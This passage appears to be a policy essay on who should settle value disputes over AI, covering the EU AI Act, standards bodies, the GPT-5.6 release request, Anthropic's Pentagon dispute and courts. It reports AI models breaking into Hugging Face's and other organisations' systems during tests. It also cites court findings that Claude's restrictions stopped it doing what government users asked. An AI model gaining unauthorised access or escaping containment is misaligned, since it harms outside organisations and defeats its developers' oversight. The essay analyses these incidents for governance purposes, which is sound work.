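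The clearest reason to involve an outside authority is that an AI company's decisions can harm outsiders. During a test run by OpenAI, its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran the test and no reason to accept OpenAI's view of how much risk was reasonable.

A dispute should also go to an outside authority if the person who would settle it stands to gain from one result. If the conflict of interest is small, that person can hand the decision to a colleague. This doesn't work for a major launch at a company where nearly every executive owns shares.

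Some disputes are about who should decide, and a company that settles one of these itself has assumed that it has the authority to do so. Sam Altman accepted part of this argument at the UN Security Council in September 2026, when he said that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). A government has the same difficulty when it rules on the limits of its own power, so a court needs to settle that kind of dispute.

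The release example has all of these features. A cyberattack would harm people who are not customers, the chief executive owns shares, and the outside groups think the public should take part in the decision.

### Where the EU AI Act leaves value choices

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring. It allows "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and policing, under strict conditions. It requires transparency for chatbots and AI-generated images, and imposes few or no duties on most other uses.

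These categories are value choices. A ban means no benefit can justify the use, while a high-risk label means the benefits may justify it if the company takes precautions. The categories have a better democratic basis than anything a company could write, because elected legislators chose them. But the Act lets a provider conclude that its own system poses no significant risk, even if the system's use is on the high-risk list. A provider that documents this conclusion can avoid most of the duties.

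The next choice is whether to accept the risk that remains after a company has reduced a high-risk system's dangers as far as it can. The European Commission's *Article 9*, the official text of the risk-management rule, requires that this risk "is judged to be acceptable". The clause doesn't specify who judges or how much risk is acceptable, though in practice the provider judges first.

*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* raised this problem before the law passed, calling the draft's approach unworkable. It recommended letting companies consider what is reasonable and weigh costs against benefits, with guidance from regulators and more involvement from interested parties. The draft covered "any" remaining risk, while the final text covers only "relevant" remaining risk and still does not define "acceptable".

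Some organisations must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Smuha (2025) explains in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* that this applies to public authorities and to anyone who uses AI to evaluate people's creditworthiness or set insurance prices. A bank, for example, must describe who its lending system could harm and what it will do about that harm. The Act doesn't set a level of harm at which the bank must give up the system, so the bank decides that too.

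Technical standards contain the least visible choices. The Commission asks European standards organisations to turn the Act's general requirements into detailed specifications. If it approves the result, it publishes a reference to the standard, making it a "harmonised standard". Authorities then assume that a company following the standard has met the requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). So a committee that specifies how to test a hiring tool for bias, and how large a gap between groups is tolerable, decides much of what fairness will mean.

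| Value choice | Who makes it | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Which uses to ban or treat as high-risk | EU legislators, though the Commission can amend the high-risk list | The European Parliament or member governments can block an amendment |
| Whether a system's remaining risk is acceptable | The provider, at first | National authorities, and anyone can complain to them |
| Whether to use a system despite its effect on rights | The organisation that uses it | National authorities. Affected people can demand an explanation of some decisions |
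| What a harmonised standard requires | Standards committees, subject to the Commission's approval | Member governments and the Parliament can object |

Someone who is refused a loan therefore has a way to complain about the system, but almost no way to challenge the standard behind it. Even the complaint will have to wait, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed most high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028.

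### Whether standards bodies should settle questions of rights

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that the AI Act would hand important decisions about rights to private standards organisations. These unelected bodies have long written specifications for lifts and toys but have much less experience of discrimination law. Most civil society groups, unlike companies, cannot pay staff to attend years of meetings. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that more than half of the members of the main European committee on AI standards came from companies and consultancies.

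Defenders of the system reply that the standards are voluntary. A company can ignore them and show in another way that it meets the law. The Commission decides what to request and can refuse to approve the result. No standard can override the Act or the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, so it can interpret them. If a standard doesn't do enough to protect fundamental rights, the Commission can write its own "common specification". The Act's recital on this power, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), calls it an "exceptional fall back solution".

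This reply is stronger as a point of law than as a prediction of what companies will do. Following the standard is usually the cheapest and safest course, so most companies will follow it, and the Commission will seldom use an exceptional power. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes harmonised standards as important for putting the law into practice but also calls for further guidance.

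Legislators can't write test procedures, so technical committees have to do some of this work. They could specify how to measure the gap in error rates between two groups and report the downsides of each possible limit on that gap. A public body accountable for its decision could then choose the limit.

### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The postponement did not affect the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including loss of control. The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover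 or €15m, whichever is higher. It can also have a model withdrawn or recalled.

In the release example, the Commission could keep the model out of Europe even if the company's board, safety committee and shareholders all wanted to launch. The company could challenge that decision in the EU's courts. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about the model's developer to the AI Office, and an independent scientific panel can alert the office to a risk. The public has no equivalent formal right to complain about a general-purpose model.

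How useful these powers are depends on the people who exercise them. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. Its first requests for information went to more than 30 providers. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise.

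### The planned investigations and the research exemption

The Commission's first serious test concerns models that had not been released. Besides OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing in the summer of 2026. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests.

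On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

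It may not have the power to make that finding. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a lawyer quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), said the law "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes from a test as having been put into service. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that it is hard to interpret how the Act applies to unreleased models because it is product legislation.

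A Commission official replied that the office would not police testing itself, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. It also told Soares that the duties on advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) likewise argues that the Act may cover models a company never releases. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to deliberate trials outside a laboratory, so it fits an accidental escape poorly.

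The comparison with a virus explains why outsiders need protection, but it doesn't show that legislators provided it. The Commission's approach would also make enforcement depend on luck. If two companies contained their models equally badly, and one model happened to attack a European business while the other attacked a business elsewhere, only the first company would have to answer to the Commission. Incident reporting has a similar weakness. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

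The Commission could avoid part of the argument by asking whether the companies kept the commitments they made when they signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. These include reassessing risks after a serious incident. In the longer run, legislators could require developers of the most capable models to contain them during tests. That would restrict research to protect outsiders, and a legislature has a much better claim to make that trade-off than an official interpreting an exemption.

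### An informal request to delay GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the US government influenced the release of an OpenAI model without using a law like the AI Act. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government had asked the company to release the model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of trusted partners first. Officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview. In *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, Stan (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

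The request came out of conversations with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, whose concern was cybersecurity. The table applies the five questions to the request and to the Commission's powers.

| Question | Commission's powers over general-purpose models | GPT-5.6 request |
|---|---|---|
| Who may bring a dispute? | The Commission can act by itself, after an alert from its scientific panel, or after a complaint from a company that builds on the model | Officials. Customers and the public had no formal route |
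| Who decides? | The Commission | OpenAI decided whether to agree, and officials then approved customers |
| By what standard? | The duties in the Act | No published standard |
| With what binding effect? | Fines, restrictions and recalls | None in law |
| Who can review the decision? | The EU's courts | Nobody, unless a court found that the request was really an order |

The informal route had advantages. Officials may know about threats they can't discuss publicly, and they can act within days, while the European route would probably have taken much longer. A preview for trusted partners is also easy to reverse, and it gives defenders time to fix weaknesses before attackers get the model.

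But a company that depends on the government's goodwill may find a request hard to refuse. Three months earlier, the government had formally labelled Anthropic a security risk after a disagreement. A hospital that officials left off the list would not know what standard it had failed to meet, and a rival on the list would have an advantage. The US Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. The ruling gives courts some basis for reviewing informal pressure, but only if somebody sues, and a company that has chosen to cooperate is unlikely to do so.

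A government could still act almost as quickly if it put each request in writing, named the official responsible, gave a reason it could publish later, and set an expiry date. If officials reject a customer, the customer should be able to ask a different official to reconsider.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic did refuse a government demand, so its case shows more about what happens when the two sides can't agree. The main events were as follows:

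- **July 2025.** Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200m, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).
- **Early 2026.** Months of negotiation failed to resolve the disagreement described earlier over "all lawful purposes", autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.
- **27 February.** President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply chain risk and bar military contractors from doing any business with it.
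- **March.** The department formally applied the label under two different laws. Anthropic challenged one in a federal court in San Francisco and the other in the appeals court in Washington, DC. The San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures before her.
- **27 August.** Lin struck down one designation. She also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.
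- **25 September.** The appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one.
- **13 October.** Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

The two courts disagreed about the government's motives. Lin found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The appeals court's majority thought the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. These motives are hard to separate here because Anthropic's contract terms expressed its views on safety.

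The majority also accepted the department's practical worry. Judge Gregory Katsas described the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The court noted that restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

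Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that the secretary skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The majority had found that Anthropic received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion.

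The appeals court upheld the designation, so the military and its contractors still cannot use Claude in Pentagon work, while the San Francisco ruling protects Anthropic's business elsewhere. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, noting that the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

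The case for the government starts with accountability, because voters can remove a president who fights a war badly but not Anthropic's directors. Commanders also have secret information that a supplier lacks, and soldiers may die if a tool's restrictions stop it from working. An AI company keeps more control over its product after the sale than a rifle maker does, because it can change the model or its restrictions. If every supplier imposed its own rules, the military's conduct would depend partly on which companies it had hired. The majority concluded that the president and the secretary must "determine how best to balance the competing risks".

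On the other side, companies are normally free to decide what they sell and to whom. A developer may also know better than its customer how a model fails, and Anthropic says AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Its objection to mass surveillance is about protecting citizens' rights from the same government that wants the tool. A promise to stay within the law offers limited protection when government lawyers interpret that law in secret. The president is only one part of an elected government, and Congress had not voted to require suppliers to drop such limits.

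The two cases are more compatible than they seem, because the government can decide what it needs and buy it from another company, and Anthropic can accept losing the contract. The argument for the label is strongest where Claude was already part of military systems and a sudden refusal could endanger people. It is much weaker for a contractor's unrelated business, which Hegseth's order also covered.

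A contract could list the excluded uses in advance, bar the company from changing the model's restrictions during an operation, and give the department six months to switch suppliers after a disagreement. Congress could also pass limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. These limits would have more democratic legitimacy than terms negotiated in private, and they would also apply to Anthropic's competitors.

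### What courts can do

Both courts ruled on whether the government had followed the law and did not have to decide whether Anthropic's limits were wise. Courts usually handle value disputes this way. How much that helps depends on who can sue, how closely judges examine the challenged decision, and what they can order.

In a US federal court, a plaintiff normally needs a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Anthropic could easily show an injury, since it says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. The outside groups in the release example would probably fail before a launch, because a general fear of harm is not enough. After a cyberattack, a hospital could sue, but it would have to prove that the model contributed. State courts may be more open to such suits. A legal non-profit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach,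 using California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

The EU's courts are also easier for companies to use than for the public. A developer can challenge a Commission decision addressed to it, but anyone else usually has to show that the decision affects them directly and individually, and the courts interpret this requirement strictly.

Judges rarely replace an expert's or a director's decision with their own. US courts ask whether an agency's conclusion was reasonable and supported by evidence, although since 2024 they have decided for themselves what an ambiguous law means. US courts are especially reluctant to second-guess the military. EU courts look for obvious errors in complex technical assessments. The Delaware law described earlier gives company directors similar latitude.

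It makes sense for judges to defer on facts they can't easily assess, such as how likely a model is to help hackers. But an agency that writes "the risk is acceptable" has combined a finding about the risk with a value choice about how much risk people should bear. A judge who defers to the whole statement leaves the value choice unexamined. Agencies and companies should therefore record the finding and the value choice separately, so that a court can check whether the law authorized the decision-maker to make that choice.

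Courts can award damages, forbid an action, or cancel a decision and send it back to whoever made it, but they are less able to design a policy. They also won't order the Pentagon to buy Claude, even if Anthropic wins on every claim.

The litigation over OpenAI's mission shows how a court can end a case without answering the question people cared about. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38m, argued that its leaders had broken a promise to run it as a charity for humanity's benefit. He sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew the case, and sued again in federal court that August. He wanted the court to order the return of billions of dollars to the non-profit, remove Sam Altman and undo the restructuring.

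In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring before a trial, but offered to hear the central claim quickly. The trial took place in the spring of 2026, and on 18 May an advisory jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue. The judge accepted that finding, so the court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk said he would appeal.

Time limits let a company plan without the risk that someone will challenge its structure many years later. Musk was also poorly placed to represent the public because he owned a competing AI company. California's attorney general declined to join his case. Before it reached trial, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had used their power to supervise charities to negotiate the restructuring terms described earlier. For disputes about a charity's purpose, a public official who can supervise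 the charity seems more useful than a donor with a grievance, as long as the official is willing to act.

### How outside authorities fail

A regulator can be captured, meaning that it comes to see disputes as the industry does. It depends on companies for information, and its staff may hope to work for them later. The AI Act also gives officials two aims that can conflict, like the dual mandates of the US regulators discussed earlier. According to a recital published by the Council of the European Union, the law is meant both to promote the use of AI and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. One sign of capture is that the regulator never rejects a company's account of its risks. By that measure, the AI Office made a good start when it found the voluntary documents insufficient. It would depend even less on companies if it had its own testers and if public money supported civil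 society experts.

**Delay.** The same recital refers to the "delayed preparation of standards", which contributed to postponing the high-risk rules. The extra time had some justification, because companies can't easily comply with requirements that nobody has specified. But this arrangement lets a slow standards committee postpone legal protection for everyone else. Legislators could instead require the Commission to issue temporary specifications when a standard is late. Enforcement is also slow. Nearly five months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, the Commission had still not opened a formal investigation, and OpenAI had launched Astra in the meantime.

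Regulators may have to apply rules written for earlier cases. The Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no dedicated rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them after ChatGPT became popular. The final law suits models on the market better than agents that escape during tests, which Scannell said it "never envisaged".

Old rules can also apply more widely than people expected. In 2018, when legislators were worried about products from companies such as Russia's Kaspersky, Congress passed the supply chain law used in the Washington case. The department later used it against an American company over a contract term. Broad wording helps a regulator respond to new dangers, but it also gives officials more power to make value choices that no legislature considered. Broadly worded laws should therefore require published reasons and early court review. Legislators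 can also make the broadest powers expire unless they vote to renew them.

A new government can disable a regulator without repealing the law it enforces. In February 2025 the new leadership of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told staff to stop nearly all their work, although Congress had created the bureau by statute. State regulators are at risk too, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

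Voters are entitled to elect a government that wants less regulation, so an institution that no election could change would pose its own problem for democracy. The EU at least postponed its rules for high-risk AI through a public vote of its legislature. A government that leaves protections in the statute book but stops enforcing them is harder to defend. Governments would find this harder to do if several bodies could enforce the law, such as federal agencies, state attorneys general and the people it protects. Having several enforcers also raises costs for companies, which may face conflicting demands, so the law should name one body to settle disagreements between enforcers.
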